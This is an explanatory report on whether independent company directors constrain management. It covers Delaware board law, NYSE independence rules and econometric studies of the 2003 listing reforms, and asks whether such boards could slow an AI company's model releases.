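# Do independent directors constrain management, and could they slow an AI company's releases?

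## What is an independent director, and what is one supposed to do?

An independent director is a board member who has no job at the company and no material business or family tie to it. An inside director also works there, usually as the chief executive or another senior manager. Independent directors now hold the majority on most large listed boards in the United States, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, approved stock-exchange rules in 2003 that require it. The reasoning is that managers run a company with other people's money, so someone who does not depend on them should monitor them. Economists have argued for more than forty years about whether outsiders do this well and whether they change what a company does. The same question now applies to the few companies that build the most capable AI systems.

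### The board and its levers

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's management. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting and with one vote per share. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. In practice, boards direct, meeting periodically while full-time executives run the company. The board decides by a majority of the directors present, so a lone dissenter cannot block a decision. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, unless directors serve staggered terms, in which case shareholders ordinarily need cause.

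A company's charter, its founding document, can change much of this. It can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. Some AI developers have used that freedom to let people or bodies that don't usually choose directors do so.

The board's strongest power over management is hiring and firing the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, lists the hiring and firing of executives among the board's own business decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. Firing an executive is a crude way to respond to a single decision, because the board then has to find somebody better quickly.

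Directors can also approve or refuse large decisions. Some, such as mergers, legally require a board vote and usually a shareholder vote as well. A product launch legally requires neither, so it comes before the board only if the directors ask to review it or the company's own rules require it. Whether a board can stop a dangerous product therefore depends first on whether launches come before it.

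Directors' remaining means of influence are pay and information. They decide how much the chief executive earns and what for, and a bonus for revenue encourages different decisions than a bonus for a clean safety record. They can demand reports and buy their own advice. Under New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules, the committee that sets pay may hire its own consultants and lawyers, and the company has to fund them. Still, most of what directors read comes from management. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, although the State of Delaware adds that they should read such material critically.

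Boards do much of their work in committees, which are smaller groups of directors. A listed company typically has an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for pay and a nominating committee that chooses candidates for the board. A Delaware board can give a committee nearly all of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that by law need a shareholder vote. Giving a committee the power to hold back a product would therefore be legally ordinary.

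Every director also owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for their benefit and not the director's own. In Delaware it has two parts, loyalty (no self-dealing, and a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law) and care (informed decisions). Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess even a decision that turns out badly if the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors usually breach the duty of care only through gross negligence. The business judgment rule applies equally to decisions to delay a product and decisions to launch one.

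### Why anyone wants outsiders on a board

Suppose a woman who owns a café moves abroad and hires a manager to run it. If he gives a job to his incompetent cousin, she loses money, but from abroad she can't easily tell whether a bad waiter or a slow month is to blame. Economists call this an agency problem, where one person makes the decisions and another bears most of the costs without seeing everything the first one sees. A large company has the same problem with thousands of owners. None of them has much reason to investigate, because each would pay the full cost of checking and share the benefit with all the others.

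*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) became the classic account of how organisations cope when the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. It splits a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking how it went and rewarding people accordingly. Fama and Jensen hypothesised that these organisations survive by keeping proposing and carrying out apart from approving and checking. A café manager may ask for a new oven, for example, but should not also approve the purchase and judge the result. At the top of a company, executives propose and carry out decisions, and the board approves and checks them. Fama and Jensen saw the same arrangement in universities, mutual funds, and large law and accounting partnerships, which they took as support for the hypothesis.

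Boards include outside directors because a board made up only of executives would be checking itself. In Fama and Jensen's account, outside directors arbitrate when managers disagree and handle tasks where managers' interests conflict most clearly with shareholders', such as setting executive pay and finding a new chief executive. Their fees are modest, but they also have a reputation to protect. Most hold senior jobs elsewhere, and a board seat lets them show other employers that they know how to keep decisions under control. If a hostile bidder buys the company to replace its management, the outside directors' own value in the job market falls.

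This argument about incentives has two weaknesses. A director might just as well want a reputation for being easy to get along with, since executives often have a say in who gets board seats. The argument also relies on takeovers as a last resort, and nobody can mount a hostile takeover of a private company, or of one whose founder holds most of the votes. Fama and Jensen still expected several top managers to sit on the board, and expected insiders to be its most influential members because they know the business. The reformers who later wrote independence into the exchange rules went further than Fama and Jensen had.

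### Who counts as independent

The NYSE definition has a general test and a list of automatic bars. Under the general test, the board must determine that a director has no material relationship with the company, either directly or through an organisation that deals with it. Whatever the board thinks, a director is not independent if any of the following holds:

- The director has worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative has been an executive officer there in that time.
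- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company within any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside fees for board service and pensions.
- The director works for the company's audit firm, a close relative is a partner there or works on the company's audit, or either of them worked on that audit within the last three years.
- The director or a close relative is, or in the last three years was, an executive officer of another company while one of this company's present executives sat on the other company's pay committee.
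- The director works for, or a close relative is an executive of, a business whose dealings with the company in any of the last three years came to more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

Nasdaq has its own version. Under both exchanges' rules, independent directors must make up a majority of the board at most listed companies, and only they may sit on the key committees. A company that has just gone public has a year to meet the majority requirement.

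The board itself decides which of its members are independent. A former chief executive can qualify three years after leaving the job, and time as interim chief executive does not disqualify a director once it ends. Owning a lot of shares is allowed too, because the NYSE is concerned with independence from management. An investor who owns a tenth of the company and has a strong interest in fast growth can therefore be an independent director.

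### What the tests miss

Friendship is the obvious gap in the definition of independence. In September 2024 the SEC announced settled charges against a former chief executive of Church & Dwight, a consumer-goods company (*James R. Craigie*, 2024). He had stood for election as an independent director without telling the board about his close friendship with a senior executive, on whose travel he had spent more than $100,000. The charge was for concealing the friendship. The law firm Foley, in *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024), called the question of when a friendship by itself ends a director's independence very fact-specific and found little guidance on it in the settlement.

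In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) counted social ties between directors and the chief executive as well as financial and family ones. This stricter test reduced the share of boards in their data that counted as independent from 87% under the usual test to 62%. The boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to results. This is a correlation, and companies with such boards may differ in other ways, but it suggests that formally independent directors can have quite different relationships with the chief executive.

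Directors' independence depends a lot on who picks them. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019), a study of chief-executive dismissals, gives two reasons for keeping the chief executive and other insiders off the nominating committee. A director who needs the chief executive's goodwill to be renominated has a reason to keep quiet, and a chief executive who helps choose directors can look for friends who pass every formal test of independence.

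The tests also don't cover expertise, and no rule requires anyone on a chemical company's board to understand chemistry. The NYSE requires expertise only on the audit committee. Its members must be able to read accounts, or learn to within a reasonable time, and at least one must have accounting or financial management experience.

These omissions matter more in court than they used to. Since Delaware amended its law in 2025, a judge hearing a challenge to a deal must presume that a listed company's director has no stake in the deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under the exchange's rules. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn the presumption. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, as the law firm Debevoise reported in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*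 (2026).

### The case for a friendlier board

The simplest objection to independent directors is that they know less about the company than insiders do. Guo and Masulis find benefits from independence, but they also describe the difficulties. Outsiders get only part of the information insiders have, and they struggle to judge how reliable it is. They usually own few shares, so they gain little from monitoring well. And the more outsiders there are, the easier it is for each to leave the work to the others.

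A subtler objection, made by Adams and Ferreira in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), is that independence can itself leave a board uninformed. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors them. A chief executive who shares what they know gets better advice, but a well-informed board also monitors more closely and may take over the decision. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it.

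A stripped-down version, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Let *A* be what good advice is worth to the chief executive, and *L* what they lose if the board overrules them. Let *q*₁ be the chance of being overruled by a board that knows the facts, and *q*₀ the chance with a board that does not. The chief executive talks if

*A* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L*.

Suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and being overruled is a loss of 50. With an easygoing board, sharing information raises the risk of being overruled from 5% to 10%, an added expected loss of 2.5, so the chief executive shares it. With a watchful board, sharing raises the risk from 5% to 45%, an added expected loss of 20, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The watchful board therefore overrules the chief executive 5% of the time, half as often as the easygoing one. Other numbers would give other answers,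 and Adams and Ferreira conclude only that a management-friendly board *can* be best, not that it usually is.

*Similarity Breeds Trust* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) finds that chief executives share more bad news with independent directors whose politics resemble their own. But *Birds of a Feather* (Lee, Lee and Nagarajan, 2014), which followed 2,695 American companies from 1996 to 2009, found that companies with this political similarity tended to have lower values, were less likely to dismiss chief executives who performed badly and were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Both findings can be true if politically similar directors hear more bad news but act on less of it.

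The friendly-board argument is strongest when the chief executive is the board's only source of information. Fama and Jensen expected boards to question lower-level managers too, and a board that can go directly to staff, auditors or outside testers depends less on the chief executive confiding in it.

### Controlled companies and public benefit corporations

In a controlled company, one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The NYSE doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but it does require an independent audit committee. A controlled company may appoint independent directors anyway, but the controlling holder can ordinarily vote them out, even when that holder is the chief executive they are supposed to supervise.

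A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets this duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests. The law firm Cooley, in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), reported a July 2026 Delaware ruling that courts could not hold such directors to the usual price-focused standard when control of the company changes hands. A board may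 therefore give up profit for safety, but the public cannot make it do so.

### Why this matters for AI companies

The developers of the most powerful AI models regularly decide whether to release a new model, inside the company or to the public, or hold it back. The executives who propose a release know far more about the model than any outsider, and they feel the pressure of competitors most directly. This is the same problem as in the café, except that much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who own no shares, and the shareholders may be as keen to release the model as the managers are. An independent director of the kind Fama and Jensen had in mind protects investors from executives, and might do that job well while still approving a dangerous model.

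It is hard to study directly whether outside directors would do more than that, because there are only a handful of such companies and their boards have short histories. Among ordinary listed companies, there are thousands of boards to compare, and many of them had to add more outside directors at one point.

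## How can a change in the rules show what independent directors cause?

Economists spent decades comparing companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few. The comparisons settled little about whether the directors matter, because companies do not choose their directors at random. Whatever led a company to choose its board may also have made it profitable or honest.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

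After two bad years, a company may add outsiders to its board to calm complaining shareholders. A researcher who then compares companies will find outsiders at the struggling ones and may conclude that outsiders do harm, even though the poor results led to their appointment. Economists call this reverse causation.

The error can also make independent directors look more effective than they are. In an example from Guo and Masulis, a director who worries about reputation may accept seats only at companies that already watch their managers closely. Independent boards and strict supervision would then occur together even if the directors added nothing. Statisticians call the company's existing strictness an omitted variable, because it affects the outcome and is correlated with independence but is missing from the data.

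Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, give the formula for the resulting error:

*b* = *B* + *d* × *f*

Here *b* is the effect of independence that the researcher measures and *B* is the true effect. The hidden factor changes the outcome by *d*, and *f* measures how strongly that factor goes along with independence. In an invented example, independent directors have no effect on a company's value, and careful management adds 10%. Of the companies with an independent majority, 70% are carefully managed, against 40% of the others. Then *B* is 0, *d* is 10 and *f* is 0.3, so the researcher measures a 3% gain from independent directors when the true gain is zero. Usually there are several hidden factors at once, and researchers can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

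Following the same company for years helps researchers rule out its permanent traits as an explanation, but not a change of strategy. Boards also often change so slowly that there is little to measure.

Companies may also choose the boards that suit them. Suppose a young drug company does best with insiders who understand the science, a mature retailer does best with outsiders, and each has the board it needs. The two could perform equally well, so comparing them would make board composition seem irrelevant, even though both would do worse if they swapped board types.

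Atanasov and Black searched 22 journals from 2001 to 2011 and found 863 empirical studies linking corporate governance to company value or some other outcome. They judged only a small minority convincing about cause and effect. Most of the convincing ones used an outside event, usually a new legal rule, that affected some companies but not others. The 2003 listing rules were an event of this kind, because they forced some companies to change their boards for reasons unrelated to their performance.

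### Enron, WorldCom and the new rules

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. WorldCom, a telephone company that had recorded billions of dollars of everyday costs as investments, went bankrupt in July 2002. Enron's board was already made up mostly of outsiders, so its collapse was weak evidence for requiring independent directors. The scandals matter to researchers because they prompted rules that bound thousands of companies that had no part in them.

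Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It requires the audit committee of every listed company to consist entirely of independent directors, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. It does not regulate who fills the rest of the board.

The SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2003) describes how the stock exchanges changed their governance standards. In February 2002 the SEC's chairman asked the exchanges to review those standards. The NYSE filed its proposal that August, and Nasdaq followed in October. Both revised their drafts, partly to match the audit-committee rule that the SEC adopted in April 2003. The SEC approved the final versions on 4 November 2003.

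The NYSE's version also required directors who are not managers to meet regularly without management. Nasdaq was looser about nominating and pay committees, since a company without them could let a majority of its independent directors make those decisions.

The exchanges gave companies time to find directors. Most had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came first. Companies with staggered boards, which elect only some of their directors each year, had until their second annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or until 31 December 2005 if that came first.

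American boards became much more independent in the early 2000s. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007 draft, published in 2010) covers 2,897 American companies from 1996 to 2005. About 76% had a majority of independent directors in 2000, and 94% did in 2005. The average share of seats held by independent directors rose from about 60% to 71%.

The requirement for a fully independent nominating committee, which picks candidates for director, changed more boards than the requirement for an independent majority. In Guo and Masulis's sample of 1,231 companies, 25% lacked an independent majority at the end of 2001, and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. By 2005, the share with an independent majority had risen by 17 percentage points, and the share with a fully independent nominating committee had risen by 43 points.

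### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can't simply compare noncompliant firms before and after the rules, because a lot else happened to companies between 2001 and 2005. Difference-in-differences deals with this by using compliant firms, which already met the rules, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-In-Differences Estimates?*, write the simplest version as

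*y*ᵢₜ = *α* + *β*₁*D*ᵢ + *β*₂*Post*ₜ + *β*₃(*D*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

The terms have the following meanings when the shock is the 2003 listing rules:

- *y*ᵢₜ is the outcome for company *i* in period *t*, such as its number of product recalls.
- *D*ᵢ is 1 for a noncompliant firm and 0 for a compliant one.
- *Post*ₜ is 1 after the rules take effect and 0 before.
- *α* is the average outcome at compliant firms before the rules.
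- *β*₁ is the gap between the two groups before the rules.
- *β*₂ is the change over time at compliant firms.
- *β*₃ is the extra change at noncompliant firms, which is the estimated effect of the rules.
- *ε*ᵢₜ is everything else that affects the outcome.

The following figures, which are invented, show product recalls per 100 companies a year.

| | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
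| Noncompliant firms | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Compliant firms | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Gap between them | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Recalls per 100 companies fell by two at noncompliant firms and by one at compliant firms, which the rules did not require to change their boards. The estimate is the difference between those changes, one fewer recall per 100 companies. In the equation, *α* is 7, *β*₁ is 3, *β*₂ is −1 and *β*₃ is −1.

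The calculation assumes that, without the rules, recalls would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can check it directly. The groups may start from different levels, as they do in the table. But if recalls at noncompliant firms would have fallen by two anyway, perhaps because those companies were young and still fixing their factories, the rules did nothing and the estimate of one is wrong. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

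Guo and Masulis needed a longer equation. A good board does not dismiss chief executives more often in general, only when they do badly, so the authors measured how strongly dismissal depends on results:

*Y*ᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = *α* + *β*(*T*ᵢ*P*ₜ) + *γ*(*T*ᵢ*R*ᵢₜ) + *δ*(*T*ᵢ*P*ₜ*R*ᵢₜ) + *π*ₜ*R*ᵢₜ + *ψX*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y* is 1 if the company forces out its chief executive in the following year, and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if the company was noncompliant at the end of 2001, *P* is 1 from 2005 onwards, and *R* is the company's performance. *π*ₜ lets the ordinary link between performance and dismissal vary by year, and *X* stands for measured characteristics such as size and the chief executive's age. *λ*ᵢ accounts for permanent differences between companies, and *λ*ₜ for anything that affected all companies in a given year. *β* is the change in how often noncompliant companies dismiss chief executives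 on average, and *γ* is how much noncompliant companies' response to performance differed from other companies' before the rules.

A negative *δ* means that the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal strengthened more at noncompliant firms than at compliant ones. With an invented *δ* of −0.05, a stock return 40 percentage points lower would raise the chance of dismissal at a noncompliant firm by 2 percentage points more than it did before the rules, on top of any change at compliant firms. Guo and Masulis found a negative *δ*.

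### Reforms in other countries

Britain moved first, in 1992, when a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a voluntary code. It recommended at least three non-executive directors and a chairman separate from the chief executive. The London Stock Exchange required companies to follow the code or explain why they had not. Companies could therefore choose whether to change their boards, so those that adopted the code may already have differed from those that declined.

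After the financial crisis of 1997, South Korea required listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won to fill at least half of their board seats with outside directors, and smaller listed companies to fill at least a quarter. Researchers can use the threshold to compare companies just above it with companies just below it.

Starting in 2000, India's market regulator put its requirements into Clause 49 of the agreement that companies sign to list their shares. Independent directors had to hold at least half of the board seats if the chair was an executive, and at least a third otherwise. The clause was mandatory, and larger companies had to comply earlier than smaller ones.

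In 2001 China's securities regulator ordered every listed company to give independent directors at least a third of its board seats by June 2003. This left researchers with no unaffected group of listed companies, so they must compare companies that started further below one third with companies that started closer to it.

Taiwan amended its Securities and Exchange Act in 2006 to let its regulator require independent directors. The regulator first required them at financial companies and the largest listed companies, which had to appoint at least two and fill at least a fifth of the board with them. Most other companies could choose whether to appoint them until the regulator widened the requirement in later years.

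Pooling such reforms helps because a coincidence in one country is unlikely to repeat itself in forty, but Baker and colleagues show that pooling can also introduce an error. When countries reform in different years, the standard regression uses early reformers as part of the comparison group for later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform adds 2 points a year to companies' value in an early-reforming country and 1 point a year in a later one. Comparing the later country with the earlier one after both have reformed gives an estimated effect of −1 point a year, although both reforms raised companies' value.

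Baker and colleagues re-examined a 2017 study of 41 countries, which had concluded that board reforms raised company value. When they used methods that avoid such comparisons, most of their estimates of the gain were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. One method still showed a gain from each country's first reform, but value at those companies had already been rising beforehand. Fauver, Li and colleagues replied in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021), defending the original conclusion with a new sample that included three countries that had not reformed. The American rules mostly avoid this problem because they took effect everywhere at nearly the same time.

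### Were the two groups alike?

Companies without an independent majority in 2001 differed systematically from those with one. Guo and Masulis found that they were on average smaller, with more room to grow and more volatile share prices. They were also less likely to have a chief executive who chaired the board, and more likely to have a large outside shareholder on it. Some may have relied on that shareholder to do the job reformers wanted independent directors to do.

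These differences matter if the groups did not move in parallel, and small, volatile companies often respond differently from others to the same events. Guo and Masulis's "after" period, 2005 to 2009, includes the financial crisis.

To address this, they used data for 1996 to 2000 to estimate how likely each company was to be noncompliant, given its size, its volatility, its chief executive's tenure and other characteristics. They then matched each noncompliant firm with compliant firms in the same industry that had a similar estimated likelihood, and compared them. Matching makes the groups more alike in the characteristics the researchers measured. Differences they could not measure remain, although the *λ*ᵢ term removes any that never change.

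Matching does not always make a study reliable. Duchin and colleagues instead used noncompliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley audit-committee rule as an instrument, meaning something that affects performance only by changing board composition. They first estimated that noncompliance raised the share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points, then related that predicted rise to performance.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, repeated the analysis using only noncompliant and compliant firms that resembled each other. Noncompliance then no longer had a statistically significant effect on board composition, so there was no clear change in boards to relate to performance. They also found that the two groups had been following different trends in performance or other important characteristics before the reforms, and they reported similar problems in other papers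 that use the same reforms. Duchin and colleagues had responded to an earlier version in *Comments on 'The Trouble with Instruments'* (2015), but Atanasov and Black kept the criticism in the published paper.

This is the most serious objection to the American evidence. An estimate can lose significance because few comparable companies are left, so the objection doesn't show that independent directors have no effect. But studies that use the 2003 listing rules deserve much less weight if they don't check that the groups were alike. The objection also applies to difference-in-differences studies, though Guo and Masulis at least try to address it by matching companies on industry and past characteristics.

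Researchers also disagree about what the years before the reforms looked like. Tosun (2021), in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, uses the same reforms and reports that performance at compliant and noncompliant firms followed similar patterns beforehand. Such findings can depend on which companies a researcher includes and which outcome they plot.

A smaller worry is that some companies began changing their boards as soon as the exchanges published their proposals, more than a year before the SEC approved them. Guo and Masulis therefore sorted companies by their boards at the end of 2001, before anyone could have reacted. Tosun concedes that companies may have partly anticipated the rules but finds that the large increase in independence at noncompliant firms came after the SEC's announcement.

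### Which change did the work?

Even with comparable groups, researchers can have trouble telling which change caused an effect, because the rules changed several things at once. In Guo and Masulis's sample, 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked a fully independent nominating committee. An improvement at those companies could come from the extra outsiders or from removing the chief executive's influence over who becomes a director. Researchers can isolate the committee's effect, because many companies had an independent majority but not a fully independent committee. They can't easily isolate the majority's effect, because almost no company had such a committee without an independent majority.

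Besides requiring independent audit committees, Sarbanes-Oxley also made chief executives and finance chiefs more accountable for their companies' accounts and required new reports on internal financial controls. Nearly all listed companies faced these provisions, so the comparison with compliant firms should remove their effect, but it does so fully only if the provisions affected both groups equally. The effects may differ with company size, because the fixed cost of new paperwork is a heavier burden for a smaller company. Guo and Masulis point out that their noncompliant firms were still worth more than $6 billion on average, much larger than the companies for which the SEC delayed some of the requirements.

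The rules may also have changed boards less than it appears, because some companies met the quota by relabelling directors they already had. For the first year after approval, the NYSE made this easier by looking back only one year for disqualifying ties. The three-year period began in November 2004, so a former executive who had left eighteen months earlier could count as independent that summer. Tosun suggests that companies may also have picked new outsiders who would not object to management's plans, which he calls "window dressing". If many companies did either, the studies measure the effect of a weak version of independence and probably understate the effect of a stronger one.

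The databases also add noise. The one Guo and Masulis used does not classify directors as independent if they ever worked for the company or have any business tie to it, so some companies it marks as noncompliant had met the exchanges' requirements all along. Such errors usually push an estimate towards zero, and Guo and Masulis's results held when they left out the doubtful cases. Compliant firms also added outsiders in these years, under pressure from investors, which makes an effect harder to see.

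A forced change also shows only what happened at companies that had avoided an independent majority until the rules required one. The rules should have hurt those companies if they had good reasons for avoiding one, and helped them if their chief executives had simply preferred friendly directors. We can learn little from either result about companies that chose independent boards for themselves.

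### One shock, many studies

Good shocks are rare, so researchers reuse them. Different teams have used the 2003 listing rules to study dismissals, pay, risk, fraud, injuries, company value and other outcomes. By convention, each team usually calls a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That standard works for a single test, but if researchers run 20 independent tests on a rule that has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

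Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, measured how often studying many outcomes of the same law produces false findings. They simulated a law that affected 10 of 293 company outcomes, and the usual tests found those 10 along with about 25 false effects. They also reviewed research on business combination laws, which American states passed to make hostile takeovers harder. Of the 114 outcomes researchers had examined, 73 were significant by the usual standard, but only 28 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Heath and colleagues did not examine the board rules, but research using those rules has the same weakness.

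One suggested rule of thumb uses the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). The usual threshold is about 2, but a new finding should reach 2.5 after five earlier findings from the same shock, and 3 after twenty. Many published results fall between 2 and 3.

The order of the tests matters as well. One approach that Heath and colleagues use tests a reform's intended effects first, against a lower statistical threshold, and raises the threshold for more distant effects. The exchanges wrote the 2003 listing rules to improve the supervision of managers after a series of accounting scandals. Under this approach, findings about dismissals and fraud therefore need less statistical support than findings about workplace injuries, which the rules were not meant to affect.

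## Do independent boards replace or overrule chief executives more often?

After the 2003 listing rules made some companies add independent directors, their boards became more likely to dismiss chief executives for bad results. Yet the few available records of board meetings show directors approving nearly everything a sitting chief executive proposes. Researchers know far less about refusals because they mostly happen in private, whereas dismissals, such as the OpenAI board's brief removal of its chief executive in 2023, are public.

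### Dismissals after the 2003 rules

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers have to infer which departures were forced. Guo and Masulis searched news archives for the reasons behind 1,902 departures between 1996 and 2010. They classed a departure as forced if the press reported a firing or a policy dispute, or if a chief executive under 60 left without a usual explanation such as illness, another job or a retirement announced six months ahead. They counted 442 forced departures, and about 2% of companies forced out their chief executive in an average year.

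The comparison excludes departures over misconduct. Mark Hurd, for example, left Hewlett-Packard in 2010 for breaking company rules, after five years in which its shares had far outperformed the market, so his case isn't evidence of how a board treats poor results. Noncompliant firms also had more misconduct dismissals than compliant ones after the reforms, so including these cases would have made the comparison harder to interpret.

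In their main test, Guo and Masulis estimated how much a drop in performance from the 75th percentile of the sample to the 25th raised the chance that a chief executive was forced out. For share prices, that is a fall of 43 percentage points, from beating the market by 23% to trailing it by 20%. Before the rules, this fall raised the chance of a forced exit at noncompliant firms by 1.5 percentage points. After the rules, it raised the chance by 2.4 points more than before, once the change at matched compliant firms was subtracted. The 2.4 points are the fall in performance (0.43) multiplied by the size of *δ*, the term in the equation for the extra link between bad results and dismissal at noncompliant firms, which was estimated at −0.0556.

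The table gives the estimates for both requirements in percentage points. The profit measure is the yearly change in operating profit relative to assets, compared with the rest of the industry.

| What the company lacked in 2001 | Performance measure | Rise in chance of forced exit before the rules | Extra rise after the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Share returns | 1.5 | 2.4 |
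| Independent majority | Profit | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fully independent nominating committee | Share returns | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Fully independent nominating committee | Profit | 0.65 | 2.1 |

These effects are large next to an average rate of 2% a year, though most chief executives still kept their jobs after a bad year. The change came mainly at companies in the worst-performing fifth of the sample, whose shares had trailed the market by 45% on average. Guo and Masulis found no significant change at the other companies.

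Of the 925 companies that already had a majority of independent directors in 2001, 61% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Once the rules required them to adopt one, their boards became significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns.

Guo and Masulis also looked at companies that lacked a fully independent committee. The chief executive sat on the committee at 68% of them. Before the rules, dismissal depended less on results at companies where the chief executive sat on the committee than at those where some other insider did. Afterwards, the link between dismissal and results strengthened more at the companies where the chief executive had been a member, and this difference was significant for share returns but not for profit.

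Companies that had to make their audit or pay committees independent showed no significant change in dismissals. This makes the main result more believable, because if Sarbanes-Oxley or the public mood after Enron had caused it, dismissals should have changed similarly at these companies too.

The separate effect of an independent majority is less certain, because Guo and Masulis could test it only indirectly and some of their results were marginally significant. Their best evidence is that the link between company performance and dismissals strengthened more at companies that started further from a majority. It strengthened significantly where fewer than 43% of directors had been independent, but not at companies closer to a majority.

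To check whether their results could be due to chance, Guo and Masulis ran the same test on 5,000 simulated reforms. Their real estimates for share returns were among the most extreme 2.5%. But the analysis uses only a few hundred dismissals over 14 years.

### Companies that already complied

Dah, Frye and Hurst (2014), in *Board changes and CEO turnover*, found that about 56% of firms that already met the required minimum of independent directors added more after Sarbanes-Oxley, while about 26% cut the number and moved closer to the minimum. At the firms that cut, poor results became less likely to lead to the chief executive's dismissal.

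In *How Sarbanes-Oxley Affects Board Changes and CEO Turnover*, a summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Dah, Frye and Hurst add that the companies that cut independent directors most were the least likely to remove a poorly performing chief executive. Among compliant firms, only those that added independent directors or removed insiders became more likely to remove one. The researchers suggest that some companies considered the extra outside directors a redundant expense after the law raised the cost of oversight, and that some managers used this argument to reduce the pressure on themselves.

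This fits with Guo and Masulis's result because the two studies looked at different companies. In both, discipline tightened where independent directors gained seats and loosened where they lost them. The studies differ on how much good the rules did overall. About 80% of the firms in Dah, Frye and Hurst's sample already complied, so roughly a fifth of the whole sample cut independent directors, about as many as the rules forced to add some.

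Their finding raises a problem for difference-in-differences. If discipline weakened at compliant firms, which are the comparison group, that could account for some of the extra 2.4 points. Guo and Masulis's raw figures suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Among the third of companies with the worst share returns, forced exits rose significantly at noncompliant firms and fell by a statistically insignificant amount at compliant ones. The two changes differed by 5.8 percentage points.

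Dah, Frye and Hurst's causal evidence is also weaker, because compliant firms chose their own board changes. A board that had already decided to stand by its chief executive might well let a critical director go.

In *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value*, Dah and Hurst (2016) found that chief executives left less often after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that boards dominated by independent directors became less likely to remove one for poor performance. The general decline is weak evidence about the effect of independent boards, because Guo and Masulis also saw forced exits fall across their sample and suspected that the financial crisis had made directors cautious. The second finding is harder to dismiss, but most boards dominated by independent directors belonged to companies that already met the rules, so it doesn't show what happened at companies that were forced to change.

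### Pay

The evidence on pay is more contested. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009) used the same rules and concluded that more independent boards paid chief executives less. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012) re-examined that result and, as Guo and Masulis summarise it, found that an independent majority had no effect on total pay, while companies that had to adopt an independent pay committee paid more.

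Higher pay doesn't necessarily mean a more lenient board, because a chief executive who is more likely to be dismissed may ask for more money to take the job. Evidence on pay therefore can't settle whether independent directors are stricter, and evidence on dismissals is a better guide.

### How often boards say no

A board can also reject a chief executive's proposals. Minutes would show how often that happens, but companies almost never release them. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. They coded every item the directors discussed in 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year at each company.

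The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, only 2.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they considered a single option, so they could approve or reject it but not choose between plans. In a fuller 2011 draft, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that outright rejections made up less than 1% of decisions. Directors refused at least part of a proposal 4.5% of the time on staff and benefits, compared with 1% on business matters.

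Some large choices never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another, the chief executive kept the board informed during the negotiations, then picked the new partner and announced the choice as an update. The directors approved the legal papers two meetings later. Only about 1% of the items in the minutes concerned strategy.

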